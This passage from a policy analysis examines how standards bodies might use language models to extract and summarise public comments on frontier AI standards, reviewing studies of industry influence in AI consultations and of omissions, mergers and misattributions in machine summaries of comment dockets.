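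Splitting can also make claims harder to extract. The model receives one passage at a time, so it may read "this test gives unreliable results" without the previous paragraph, which names the test. Sending the neighbouring paragraphs with each passage would help, but would cost more.

### Why exact quotations don't reveal omissions

Bertaglia and colleagues call the requirement for exact quotations "verbatim grounding." It deals with a well-known fault of language models, which sometimes produce plausible statements with no basis in the source. Software can search the original passage for each quotation and flag any that it can't find. In their run, 99.1 percent of the quotations matched, which left about 190, few enough for one person to check in a day.

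The match rate does not show that the model understood the quotations. The model could copy a sentence correctly but file it under the wrong topic, or quote an argument that the writer went on to reject. The researchers also accepted approximate matches, which allow for small differences such as a letter misread by OCR. If the matching is loose enough, it might also accept a quotation that is missing the word "not".

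Omitted claims are a bigger problem, because the software checks only the quotations that the model produces. If a submission makes ten claims and the model extracts eight, each with a genuine quotation, the match rate is 100 percent even though two claims are missing.

To find omissions, someone has to start from the submissions. For example, staff could read a random sample of 50, list every claim they find, and check how many the model extracted. Bertaglia and colleagues have not yet published such a test, and list a systematic evaluation of the extracted topics as future work. A random sample would reveal a common fault but could easily miss a rare one, such as the loss of the only submission that explains why a safety test fails.

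The system makes some gaps easier to find. The dashboard lists 4,187 submissions with at least one extracted topic, which leaves about 135 with none. Staff could read all of those in an afternoon if most are short web-form responses.

### Connecting claims to provisions and replies

The last step is to connect each claim to the provision it concerns and to the body's reply. Bertaglia and colleagues had no provisions to link to, because the Digital Fairness Act consultation came before there was a draft law. Their system traces every topic to a quotation, the passage around it and the original submission. A standards body would have to add the links to provisions and replies.

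In the incident-reporting example, one entry would identify the provision that sets the 30-day limit and record the request to shorten it to three days. It would include the reason for the request, that other developers could check for the same fault, and a quotation from each of the six submissions that made this argument. The body could write one reply to all six, perhaps agreeing to require a short notice within three days but keeping the 30-day limit for the full report. A separate entry would cover the campaign letter's argument about affected people, with its own reply and the number of copies received.

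A US agency could publish a single reply to all six, and an ANSI committee could use the links to send the reply to each of them. Software can also draft replies, and Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, lists responding to comments among the possible uses of AI in rulemaking. Drafting replies is riskier than sorting comments, because a model can write a plausible reason for rejecting a claim even if nobody at the agency has considered the claim.

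The body could publish the entries before it finalises the standard and give everyone who commented a week or two to check their own. Commenters know what they meant, which helps them notice a missing claim or a misleading quotation. In the EU process, participants could not easily check what the contractors had passed on to the chairs. Large companies would probably check their entries more carefully than individuals would, so staff should focus their own checks on submissions from people and groups with less time.

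## Does industry knowledge dominate AI consultations?

If a standards body recorded each claim with its author and the reply it received, outsiders could check whether companies get what they ask for more often than other commenters do. Researchers have begun to build similar records from past consultations, some of them on AI. Their findings seem to conflict, partly because "dominate" can mean several things. Companies might file most of the submissions, supply most of the evidence, set the terms of the discussion, or get their claims into the final text. Any of these can happen without the others, so a company that sends one letter among a thousand could still write the sentence that the body adopts.

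### Who files

Companies sent a minority of the submissions in all three of the AI consultations that Aaronson and Moreno compared in *Lost in Translation* (2025). Australia asked about responsible AI in 2023. In 2024, Colombia asked about a roadmap for ethical AI, and the US asked about AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download.

| Commenters | Australia | Colombia | United States |
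|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 161 | 1 | 241 |
| Companies and trade associations | 136 | 18 | 39 |
| Universities, think tanks and research groups | 66 | 42 | 25 |
| Non-profits | 65 | 3 | 17 |
| Government bodies and others | 19 | 9 | 4 |
| Total | 447 | 73 | 326 |

The Australian column covers only the submissions that the government published, out of 510 it received. Colombia's 18 private-sector responses include unions.

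Companies and their associations sent 30 percent of the submissions in Australia, 25 percent in Colombia and 12 percent in the United States. When individuals are excluded, their share rises to 48 percent in Australia and 46 percent in the United States, making them the largest group of organisations in both. These higher figures are probably more relevant to a body concerned about long technical submissions, because individuals usually write briefly.

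The pattern is similar in a larger collection of US dockets on AI. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments of at least two pages. Businesses sent 709 of them (27 percent), more than any other group. Trade associations were counted separately, so industry's combined share was higher.

Across all subjects, individuals greatly outnumber everyone else. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 US agencies between 2016 and 2026 for *DOCKET*. In the 8.27 million they could analyse by type of commenter, about 7.7 million came from individuals, 287,000 from advocacy groups and 164,000 (2 percent) from industry. A language model assigned these types by reading the comments, and it couldn't classify roughly one in ten.

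These totals differ sharply from those for the air toxics rules Wagner studied, where industry sent more than three quarters of the comments, but both can be right. A few prominent rules attract most of the public's comments, while the typical rule attracts very few. Industry could therefore send 2 percent of all comments and still be nearly the only commenter on most technical rules. For a frontier AI standard, the useful figure is how many companies and how many outsiders comment on each provision.

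NITRD removed duplicates and submissions it considered non-responsive before it posted the 10,068 responses on the AI Action Plan. The posted responses therefore can't show how many people wrote in or how large any campaign was.

The way a government asks for comment also affects who responds. More than half of Colombia's responses came from academics, and only one came from someone responding purely as an individual. Aaronson and Moreno argue that none of the three governments advertised widely enough to reach a broad public, and that the people who respond to such calls tend to be policy insiders. Less than one percent of the population responded in each country. That figure is weak grounds for criticism, since hardly any consultation reaches one percent, but the narrow mix of respondents in Colombia supports their argument.

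### Who supplies evidence

Tran and colleagues studied what evidence commenters give to regulators. They searched the Federal Register, the US government's journal of rules and notices, for AI terms and got 208 results. From these they kept 40 dockets at ten agencies. Each docket mentioned AI or a related term, such as "large language model", and led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. The dockets contained 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, about 80 percent of which came from individuals. They also dropped campaign copies, files without readable text, and every attachment after the first in a submission, which left 2,664 comments.

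A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then picked out the citations. When tested against comments the researchers had marked up by hand, it had F1 scores between 0.81 and 0.86 for the different parts of a citation. Of the 26,540 citations the researchers classified, 54 percent were to websites, 20 percent to research articles, 19 percent to government sources and 6 percent to legal sources.

Longer comments cite more, so the researchers compared comments of equal length across groups. They also allowed for differences between organisations and between dockets. The table gives each group's citation rate as a multiple of the rate for companies. The first column of figures comes from a separate model.

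| Commenters | All citations | Research articles | Government sources | Legal sources | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Universities | 2.40 | 8.16 | 1.59* | 1.19* | 1.52* |
| Civil society groups | 2.32 | 3.39 | 2.04 | 2.20 | 2.55 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 5.57 | 3.41 | 2.84* | 1.63* |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 1.13* | 2.29 | 3.33 | 1.73 |
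| Individuals | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

*Not a statistically significant difference from companies.

A company comment of typical length has an estimated four or so citations, so a university comment of the same length would have nine or ten. The universities' lead comes mostly from research articles, whereas civil society groups cite more of every type of source. In the model by type of source, all 2,664 comments come from only 26 dockets. The other 14 dockets may have had no comments left after the researchers removed the short ones.

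The researchers also expected companies to cite their own work more than others did, as an earlier study of the food industry had found. But the differences between groups were too small to be reliable. 38 organisations made 54.8 percent of all self-citations. They were 13 civil society groups, 10 companies, nine universities and six trade associations.

In the paper's table, 40.3 percent of the research that universities cited was their own, compared with 15.6 percent for companies. This contradicts the paper's discussion, which says that business commenters most often refer to their own research. But when companies did cite their own papers, they cited more preprints, which have not been through peer review. Preprints made up 64.1 percent of those papers, compared with 38.5 percent for universities.

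Preprints made up 41.9 percent of the research that commenters cited, and the groups did not differ reliably in how often they cited them. Staff who check the sources in a comment on AI will therefore often have to judge the research themselves, whichever group submitted the comment.

Tran and colleagues conclude that their data give little support to the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. This finding is evidence against one simple version of Wagner's theory, in which companies overwhelm an agency with references, but it is much weaker evidence against the theory as a whole.

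Wagner worried about control through volume, so holding comment length constant removes much of what concerned her. If the researchers used natural logarithms, as seems likely, their estimates imply that doubling a comment's length multiplies its expected citations by 2.40. This happens to equal universities' lead over companies at the same length, so a company comment twice as long as a university's would cite about as many sources and take twice as long to read.

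Excluding attachments has a similar effect. Wagner expects parties to attach evidence so that they can rely on it later in court, but the researchers set aside every file after the first. Only 165 submissions had several attachments, and many of the extra files were copies in another format, so this may not have changed the averages much. But a few very large attachments could take up much of a small staff's time.

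Removing the short comments probably distorted the comparison between companies and universities less, because one-paragraph letters seldom cite anything. But it means the 2,664 can't be used to measure public participation.

Citations also leave out what companies know but haven't published. A developer might report, without citing anything, that a safety test failed in its internal trials, and this may be the most useful sentence in the docket. Tran and colleagues mention a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. Unpublished test results could therefore carry more weight with staff than a page of references. Published company evidence may also look less formal than it is, because a technical report on a developer's website can be counted as a website rather than as research.

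The choice of dockets is also a limitation, because many have not led to a regulation and the responses include guidance and white papers. Wagner's theory predicts less excess information in such proceedings, so a better test would use binding AI rules that companies could challenge in court.

Tran and colleagues interpret their results with a typology from the political scientist Roger Pielke, in which an "issue advocate" uses evidence to narrow the choice of policies and an "honest broker" uses it to widen the choice. They classify companies as issue advocates and civil society groups as honest brokers, because civil society groups cite more sources of every type. But a campaign group can cite laws, research and news articles that all support the same policy. The researchers acknowledge that they did not record which policies a comment supported or how it used each citation, so their data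 don't fully support these labels.

Fewer citations don't necessarily make company comments easier to assess, either. Staff can look up a cited source and decide whether it supports a claim, but they may have no way to check an uncited claim about a developer's own systems.

### Whose terms frame the question

A group can shape a consultation by getting everyone to discuss the subject in its terms. If a draft treats incident reporting mainly as a cost to developers, people who want earlier reports will have to argue about costs before anyone considers their other reasons.

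The main AI example is the public consultation on the AI Action Plan. In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) used software to find the topics in the submissions and compared them with those in the finished plan. Individuals were strongly concerned about AI's effects on life, while other groups wrote more about its development. The researchers suggest that the plan mainly reflects the private sector's concerns about security, policies and development, with individuals' concerns less prominent.

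This is consistent with industry influence, but the administration could also have written much the same plan without reading any submissions. In January 2025, before anyone commented, an executive order had called for both the plan and the removal of barriers to American leadership in AI. Companies could also see what the administration wanted and use its language in their submissions, in which case the government influenced the comments.

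Documents that cover the same topics can also take different positions. A company and the government may both write about security while the company opposes the export controls that the government wants. To find evidence of influence, researchers would need to compare specific requests with specific actions, then look for requests that the administration had not already favoured. Even a clear case would be weak evidence about standards because, according to IAPP's *AI in every home*, the plan does not bind federal agencies, although three executive orders issued with it do.

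Industry respondents to the same consultation did not agree on how to frame AI. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 submissions closely and used a language model to classify the full set. They assigned each comment two of six outlooks, such as "accelerationist", which emphasises speed and deregulation, and "safety advocate", which emphasises catastrophic risks.

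Companies broadly supported American leadership, innovation and light regulation. But older firms that sell technology to businesses often presented themselves as advocates of responsible AI, while frontier developers and internet platforms tended to be accelerationist, and venture capital firms strongly so. Hardly any companies other than Anthropic made safety their main concern. Universities, advocacy groups and others in the "civil society" category put more emphasis on trust, civil liberties, copyright and reducing harm.

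The contrast is hard to use as a measure of industry power because the civil society category is so broad. It includes individuals, large companies outside the technology sector such as JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo, and every trade association, including any that speak for AI companies.

The researchers also discarded 485 comments that they thought had no constructive policy content. One commenter had dismissed AI as a scam with no place in America's future. That comment would have given officials little help with drafting, but a study of who sets the terms of a debate needs to include comments like it, because they reject the premise that the country should lead in AI.

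Data from other fields show more clearly how each group frames its concerns. Spangher and colleagues had a language model assign one main concern to each claim. The main concern was economic in 63 percent of industry's claims and legal in 67 percent of law firms' claims. Labour unions focused on safety (39 percent) and economic matters (30 percent). Individuals' claims were spread more widely, with environmental impact (35 percent) and public health (20 percent) the most common concerns.

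The subjects of the rules explain only part of these differences, which persist when groups comment on the same rule. In 292 dockets with enough claims to compare, the mix of concerns varied between groups, though less than half as much as it did across different dockets.

Spangher and colleagues see this as large-scale confirmation of information capture. They argue that economic claims fit the cost-benefit analysis that agencies perform, and that legal claims trigger duties under the APA. Such claims may well be easier for an agency to use. But the figures measure what each group writes about, and companies would naturally write about costs even if agencies ignored them. To confirm capture, the researchers would have to show that agencies gave economic and legal claims more weight than they deserved.

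Scientific or technical evidence was the main concern in 14.7 percent of industry's claims. This was the highest share of any group, but only slightly above expert organisations' 13.6 percent. The share for individuals was 0.2 percent. Each claim gets only one label, so a technical argument about the cost of a test may count as economic.

The questions a standards body asks about frontier AI may do more to determine what a consultation covers than anything commenters write. In its request on agent security, NIST asked how to assess and limit agents, which invited engineering answers. A union could have written about how agents affect its members' jobs, but staff looking for answers to NIST's questions would have had little use for the letter.

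### Whose claims change the text

Spangher and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on what happens to comments. They first grouped near-identical comments, then used language models to break each rule into provisions and each comment into claims. Software searched for likely matches between claims, provisions and agency replies, and a model judged the plausible ones.

The large totals call for some caution because 30.6 million of the 42.3 million comments went to the FCC, and the researchers have not yet run their matching on the full set. Among agencies with comments on the main federal website, they recovered usable text for 71 percent on average but only 43 percent for NIST. That was the lowest figure, so the dataset is weakest for the agency that writes most federal guidance on frontier AI.

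The researchers linked about 18 percent of comments to an agency response. When they counted near-identical comments once and estimated the rate from samples, they found responses to between 27 and 87 percent of distinct comments, depending on the agency. The software may have missed some replies, so agencies didn't necessarily ignore the unlinked comments. In the replies the software found, agencies agreed with 25 percent of the comments, partly agreed with 11 percent and disagreed with 35 percent. The remaining replies were mostly acknowledgements or unclear.

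To measure uptake, the researchers took 1,000 pairs in which the software had matched a claim with a provision in the final rule. The agency had modified a proposed provision in 800 pairs and added a new one in the other 200.

| What happened to the claim | Modified provisions | Added provisions |
|---|---|---|
| The agency adopted its wording | 10.8% | 26.0% |
| The agency dealt with it in other words | 11.8% | 32.0% |

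The headline range of 11 to 26 percent doesn't mean that agencies adopt that share of all comments. The sample leaves out claims about provisions that stayed the same, which makes uptake look more common. It also leaves out provisions that the agency deleted, so getting a requirement removed doesn't count as a success.

A person relabelled 70 of the cases without seeing the model's answers and confirmed 80 percent of those the model had marked as adopted wording. The person also found shared language in most of the cases the model had labelled differently, so the model's labels don't seem to overstate the rate.

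When a final rule adopts a commenter's wording, that is an uncertain sign that the commenter succeeded. In one of the researchers' strongest examples, the Federal Aviation Administration proposed a restricted area of airspace. A commenter argued that a temporary flight restriction would be more suitable because the area would be active on fewer than 36 days a year. The final rule kept the restricted area but limited its use to 36 days a year. The commenter may have secured that limit, but the agency rejected the main request.

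These uptake figures combine all types of commenter, so they don't show whether companies succeed more often than unions or universities. Industry makes mostly economic claims, but that doesn't show how often it succeeds, because agencies could reject most of those claims.

Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) points to a further problem with using agencies' replies as evidence of influence. As Tran and colleagues report, the study analysed 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record they can defend in court while keeping control of the policy.

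Balla and colleagues found that EPA mentioned organisations' comments far more often than mass campaigns. The extra mentions may partly reflect EPA's fear of being sued. If so, they are evidence that companies get more of the agency's attention, but not necessarily that they get more of what they want. NIST has less reason to cite comments defensively when it writes voluntary guidance, so a mention from NIST might mean more.

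But a commenter can also succeed without changing the text. For example, a draft might give developers 30 days to report an incident, and a company might ask the body to keep that limit while an outsider asks for three days. If the limit stays at 30 days, the company has prevailed over the outsider. A study that counts only changes to the draft will miss this, and the omission matters most when companies helped shape the draft.

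The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, whom Tran and colleagues cite, makes the related point that a final rule may match what one group wanted without that group having captured the regulator. Officials may side with a company on a technical provision because the company was right. Existing studies rarely distinguish this from undue influence, and none of the uptake results concern a frontier AI standard.

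Aaronson and Moreno conclude that officials in Australia, Colombia and the United States did not appear responsive to the few people who took part, and created no feedback loop between comments and policy. If officials largely ignored the comments, industry can't have dominated through them, though it could still have had influence in other ways.

### Influence outside the comment record

Alongside its written consultation, Australia held three ministerial roundtables with 64 participants, eight other roundtables with 140, and a virtual town hall with 345. The government released no details of who attended, so Aaronson and Moreno could not compare the attendees with the people who wrote in. A company that sent a cautious two-page submission may also have spoken at length with the minister.

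Tran and colleagues accept that industry probably has more power in places they did not study. They say AI companies have an enormous advantage over other groups in the media, lobbying and congressional testimony, and for the media they cite *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) by Abeba Birhane and colleagues. They also cite it for the idea that regulatory capture can work through how evidence is produced and framed. They cite *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) by Kevin Wei and colleagues on regulators' dependence on expertise that companies are best placed to supply.

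Industry influence on research could make a docket look more balanced than it is. Companies control much of the data and computing power that AI research needs, and they fund academic work. A university may cite a paper written by a company's researchers, or one that depended on access the company granted. Tran and colleagues would count that citation as evidence from a university, because their measure of self-citation covers only papers from the commenter's own organisation. The paper may be excellent, but the company would have influenced which questions the researchers studied.

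Companies may also influence whether a body writes a binding rule at all. Tran and colleagues cite Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge, who argue that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies. Even a perfectly balanced consultation on such a standard could come after the choice that mattered most to the companies. But a government might also choose a voluntary standard because it lacks the knowledge to write a good rule, or because its leaders oppose regulation anyway.

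Researchers need evidence from outside the comment record. For the EU code of practice, for example, developers had separate workshops with the chairs, and researchers could not learn what developers gained there from the written submissions alone.

### Data that would settle the question

Counting the changes between the public draft and the final text of a frontier AI standard would not settle whether industry knowledge dominated the consultation. Suppose developers and outside groups disagree over 40 provisions, and the draft favors developers on 28 and outside groups on 12. If the standards body switches three provisions in each direction after the comment period, the changes are evenly split, but the final text still favors developers on 28.

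Developers and outsiders each won three changes. But developers won a quarter of the 12 provisions that went against them in the draft, while outsiders won about a tenth of their 28. The final text still favours developers on 28 of the 40 provisions. Most of their advantage was already in the draft before the public saw it, and the comments can't explain how it got there.

A body could make a proper comparison possible by keeping and publishing:

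- every version of the text, including those from before the first public draft
- a dated list of meetings and private messages about the standard, with the participants and the provisions they discussed
- each claim about a provision, including requests to leave it unchanged
- the evidence behind each claim, who produced or paid for it, and whether outsiders could examine it
- the reason for accepting or rejecting each claim

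A developer may have good reasons to keep the results of a biological test private, and publishing them in full could help someone misuse a model. The standards body could instead record that it received the results, which provision they concerned, and who checked them.

With these records, researchers could compare how often each group succeeded on provisions where the groups disagreed. They should account for how much each request would have changed the draft, since a request to correct one word is easier to grant than a request for a new test. They would also need to study several standards, or many provisions, so that a few large disputes don't determine the result.

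Success rates alone would not show whether developers won because they knew more or because the body deferred to them. The body could have independent evaluators check a random sample of disputed factual claims, including both claims it accepted and claims it rejected. One such claim might be a developer's statement that a proposed test gives unreliable results. If developers' claims proved correct more often than other people's, at least some of their success would be justified. Evidence of undue deference would be that the body accepted developers' claims more readily than equally accurate claims from outsiders.

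NIST's draft on uplift would be a good place to start because it is still open for comment. NIST could ask commenters to identify the provision, the change they want and the source of their evidence. It would have to use calendars and emails to reconstruct the contacts that shaped the draft before November 2026.

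## Do machine summaries keep what people said?

A record of who asked for what, and who got it, is only as good as the list of claims behind it. On a large docket a language model will probably compile much of that list, and it can misrepresent the submissions in several ways. In the incident-reporting example, with its 30 technical submissions and 9,000 campaign letters, a summary could:

- invent a claim, such as a demand for fines that no commenter made
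- omit a claim, such as the proposal for a short notice
- merge claims that differ, for example by filing the six technical requests for a three-day deadline with the four proposals for a short notice, as "wants faster reporting"
- lose track of who made a claim, for example by crediting developers with the campaign letter's argument about affected people
- misstate how common a claim is, for example by attributing the short-notice proposal to "most commenters" when only four made it

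A summary that drops a condition also invents a claim. If an engineer writes that a test is unreliable for small models, and the summary just calls the test unreliable, the summary contains a claim that nobody made. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), which examines checklists for judging summaries of conversations, has separate checks for lost conditions, altered figures, wrongly attributed statements and misleading mergers. A summary can pass one of these checks and fail the rest, so a high score is of little use unless the body knows which faults the score covers.

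### What the published tests can detect

Invented claims are the easiest to find because the checker has a sentence to compare with the source. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports a check of a sample of 90 news summaries, in which an annotator found 19 sentences (2.2 percent) that contradicted the article and 144 (16.4 percent) that the article did not support. Nine sentences were entirely made up, each in a different summary, so a tenth of the summaries contained one. News articles are easier to summarise than technical submissions, but a body that requires exact quotations would probably catch most inventions of this kind.

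Smaller distortions are harder to notice. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) gives an example in which a model summarising a technical paper reported a specific range of results for one method, when the paper gave only a wider range covering four methods. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared model and human summaries of 100 medical articles and found that the odds of a summary containing a generalised conclusion were almost five times as high for the models. The models in that comparison, such as GPT-4 Turbo and ChatGPT-4o, are now old, but the newer ones among them overgeneralised more, so a body shouldn't assume the problem has gone away.

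*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) is the most relevant test for omissions. The researchers collected 300 written opinions from Americans on each of ten questions and had 18 models summarise them. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated how well a summary represented it. The researchers used these ratings to train a small model that scores, from 0 to 1, how well a summary represents an opinion.

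They then collected 1,000 more opinions on each of two questions, about tariffs and about how AI changes people's lives. The summaries were worse at representing people who thought most Americans disagreed with them, whose scores were lower than everyone else's by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers also used software to pick out opinions with unusual content, such as a comment that tariffs help restart conversations about race. These scored 0.03 lower than the rest on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. When the researchers picked opinions at random instead, the difference was at most 0.002. The models were therefore more likely to leave out unusual opinions.

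These gaps look small, but the best and worst of the 18 models were only about 0.07 apart in overall score. A more serious problem is that the scoring model is imprecise. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings, and general-purpose language models matched those ratings less well, with correlations no higher than 0.4. A standards body therefore can't assume that one chatbot will reliably grade another's summary.

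*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) proposes testing for omissions by changing one fact in the source and measuring how much less likely the existing summary becomes, rather than relying on a model's judgment of what is missing. If a submission reports that a safety test misses 5 percent of dangerous models, and changing this to 50 percent doesn't change the summary's likelihood, the summary probably doesn't depend on that fact. Someone has to choose the fact first, so the method can check whether a summary reflects a known objection but can't find one that staff have overlooked.

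In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarise European Parliament debates to test whether summaries leave people out or mix them up. They checked each speaker separately, because standard scores can stay high when a summary reverses one speaker's position or omits a speaker whose views resemble someone else's. The models tended to omit speeches from the middle of a debate. They also represented speakers of languages other than English less faithfully, which matters for an EU consultation. They did better with left-of-centre parties, mainly because they left out fewer of those parties' speakers.

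Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not help. The bias against the middle of the debate shrank when each speech was summarised separately, under headings such as position, argument and proposal, before the results were combined. The gaps between parties and languages remained. Standards bodies can easily copy this method because each submission is already a separate document.

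Two methods check whether a summary misrepresents how common each opinion is. In *REFER* (2025), one model counts how often each opinion occurs, another compares the summary with those counts, and a third revises it. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) uses a model to check summaries of reviews for missing or unsupported opinions, reversed stances and misleading impressions of how widely a view is shared. Both methods depend on a model identifying the opinions correctly. If the model counts the six requests for three days and the four two-stage proposals as one opinion, a summary can match the count of ten and still be wrong.

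Mergers like that are the hardest fault to test for, because reasonable people may disagree about which claims belong together. The most useful evidence comes from *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026), which compared how four models sorted the same federal docket.

| Fault | Tests that bear on it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invented claim | Quotation matching; sentence checks, as in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* | A genuine quotation appears under the wrong topic |
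| Omitted claim | *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*; Cunningham and colleagues; *COVERAGE-TRACE* for a chosen fact | A good average hides the loss of a rare claim |
| Merged claims | Najera and colleagues | Models agree on the same bad merger |
| Wrong author | Cunningham and colleagues | The author's name is right but a condition is missing |
| Wrong frequency | *REFER*; *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* | The count itself rests on a bad merger |

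### Four models read one docket

The docket held 1,260 comments on new rules proposed by the US Department of Agriculture for what shops must stock to accept SNAP benefits, which help people on low incomes buy food. Najera and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium to decide whether the writer of each comment supported or opposed the rules, and to state the main argument in one or two words. Each model did this five times, with differently worded instructions.

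All four models were good at recognising support and opposition. On 150 comments that the researchers had labelled themselves, average accuracy ranged from about 93 percent for GPT-5.4 to 96 percent for Mistral. But the models divided the arguments into themes differently. Mistral produced an average of 137 themes and Llama 162, while Gemini produced 232 and GPT-5.4 produced 237. An official using GPT-5.4 would have received a list over 70 percent longer than one using Mistral, although the two models would have scored about the same on a standard accuracy test.

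The researchers measured how far two lists of themes overlapped with Jaccard similarity, the same ratio of shared to distinct items that MinHash estimates for wording. Suppose two models produce these lists:

- food access, store costs, spoilage, small shops
- food access, expense, perishability, small business impact

The two lists share one label out of seven, so their similarity is 1/7, or about 0.14. Yet a reader would probably say they contain the same four themes. If software treated each pair of synonyms as one label, the similarity would be 4/4, or 1.

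In the SNAP study, two runs of the same model with different instructions had an average similarity of 0.13, while runs of two different models averaged 0.03. The choice of model therefore seems to matter more than the wording of the instructions. Najera and colleagues caution that differences in vocabulary may explain part of the gap. In a smaller test, they used software to group labels with similar meanings and found that the models still often chose different themes, but they regard this as only a partial check.

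The researchers also classified the disagreement over each comment. When the models could choose their own labels, all four agreed on only 18 comments (1.4 percent). On 987 (78.3 percent), they gave three or four different themes, which the researchers call deep disagreement. That figure probably overstates the difference in substance. In one of the paper's examples of deep disagreement, all four models identified the writer as opposing the rule, and their labels included "Reduced Access", "Access Loss" and "Access Concerns". The choice among these labels would mislead few officials. Also, 475 of the 1,260 comments were near-copies of nine campaign letters, so a disagreement about one letter could count dozens of times.

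### Why a fixed list of topics can hide disagreement

A standards body might try to avoid this problem by giving every model the same list of topics. Najera and colleagues tested this with 17 categories that nutrition researchers had developed from a sample of the same docket. Each model sorted the comments ten times.

| Result for each comment | Free choice of labels | Fixed categories |
|---|---|---|
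| All four models agree | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| Two different themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| Three or four different themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement over support or opposition | 6.3% | 8.7% |

The researchers claim in one place that the categories "eliminate" deep disagreement, but 156 comments still had it. Their main point is that much of the disagreement disappeared from view without anyone resolving it. The model's instructions were to choose the most prominent argument when a comment made several. One convenience store worker complained that keeping a minimum number of items on display would waste perishable food. A model could reasonably file that comment under perishability or cost, but the table of results would show only one.

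Agreement was also a poor guide to accuracy. The models matched the human choice of category for 41 to 70 percent of the 150 comments. Mistral scored lowest, although it had been the best at recognising support and opposition when it could choose its own labels. A body that tested models only on support and opposition could therefore pick the one that sorts arguments worst.

Fixed categories are still useful, and the nutrition researchers' list was probably more helpful to an official than 237 labels. For a draft standard, the standards body could fix the list of provisions and let a submission have any number of claims under each. The model could then keep an argument about cost even when the same writer also mentioned spoilage.

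### What happened when the readers saw each other's labels

Najera and colleagues next chose 40 comments, ten for each kind of agreement or disagreement, and asked the four models and one human annotator to label them independently. They then gave each model the other models' labels and let it revise its own. The annotator saw the models' labels from both rounds.

| Reader | Kept own theme | Moved to another reader's theme | Chose a new theme |
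|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 31 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31 | 9 | 0 |
| Mistral Medium | 23 | 11 | 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 5 | 12 |
| Human annotator | 19 | 12 | 9 |

The annotator changed more labels than any model did, and in nine cases chose a theme that none of the readers had offered in the first round. In one case, a student dietitian wrote that the rule would help families who couldn't afford healthy food. The annotator first labelled this as a benefit to less affluent people, but broadened it to public health after seeing a passage one of the models quoted. The models' labels helped the annotator reconsider the comment as well as choose among the themes already offered.

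These counts don't show whose labels were better, and they depend heavily on which labels count as the same theme. Llama chose a new theme in half of the comments under the software's grouping, but in only 30 percent after the researchers merged similar groups by hand. The study also had only one annotator, and another person might have revised far fewer labels.

The 12 moves to a model's theme suggest that people who see a model's answer first will agree with it more often than they would have on their own. This is a reason to discount reviewers' high agreement with the British government's Consult tool. Staff who check a summary should list the claims in a submission before they look at the model's list.

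Running several models would also help staff decide what to read. With the fixed categories, the models either disagreed deeply or split over support and opposition on 266 of the SNAP comments (21 percent). Staff could read those closely before the rest. Agreement among the models would not prove that they had read the other comments correctly, because all four might miss the same technical point.

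### Models that write comments

A body might also ask a model to predict comments before anyone has submitted them. Spangher and colleagues tested this with DOCKETBench, a benchmark built from 558 of the federal dockets in their collection. They gave each model a proposed rule, asked how the rule should change, and compared the answers with the comments the agency had received.

Without special instructions, 18 to 30 percent of the claims a model wrote matched a claim by a real commenter. Most of the rest made a different point about a topic that commenters had raised. An unmatched claim could still be a good one that nobody thought of, so the figure measures how closely the model's claims resemble the public's, not the quality of the advice.

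The models' claims also used a narrower range of arguments. Procedural points made up 60.3 percent of GPT-5-mini's claims but 15.7 percent of people's. Only 5.1 percent of its claims opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30.4 percent of people's, and hardly any drew on experience. On issues that both a model and real commenters raised, most models' claims agreed most often with those from government or industry and least often with those from labour unions. Llama 3.3 70B's claims agreed with 47 percent of government claims and 26 percent of union claims. The gap was much smaller for GPT-5, whose claims agreed with 68 percent of industry claims and 61 percent of union claims.

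Telling the models to write as a union member or an industry representative improved the match only slightly, raising GPT-5's share of matching claims from 18.1 to 20.3 percent. Giving GPT-5 facts taken from comments on other rules raised the share to 24.7 percent. The researchers conclude that a lack of information limited the models more than a lack of instructions.

That conclusion is also the main reason not to apply these results directly to summaries. A model that summarises a union's submission is given the union's arguments, whereas the models in DOCKETBench had to guess them. Spangher and colleagues worry that a summarising tool would drift towards procedural arguments in the same way, but they did not test one. The models they used are also no longer the most capable. A standards body could test their concern by checking whether its tool omits more claims from unions and individuals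 than from companies.

The labels behind the benchmark also need more checking. The main text says people validated 50 labels from each of eleven steps, but the appendix records ten or fewer per step. In a separate blind check of 52 pairs of claims, a person and the model that judged whether claims matched agreed on 87 percent.

### Simulated participants

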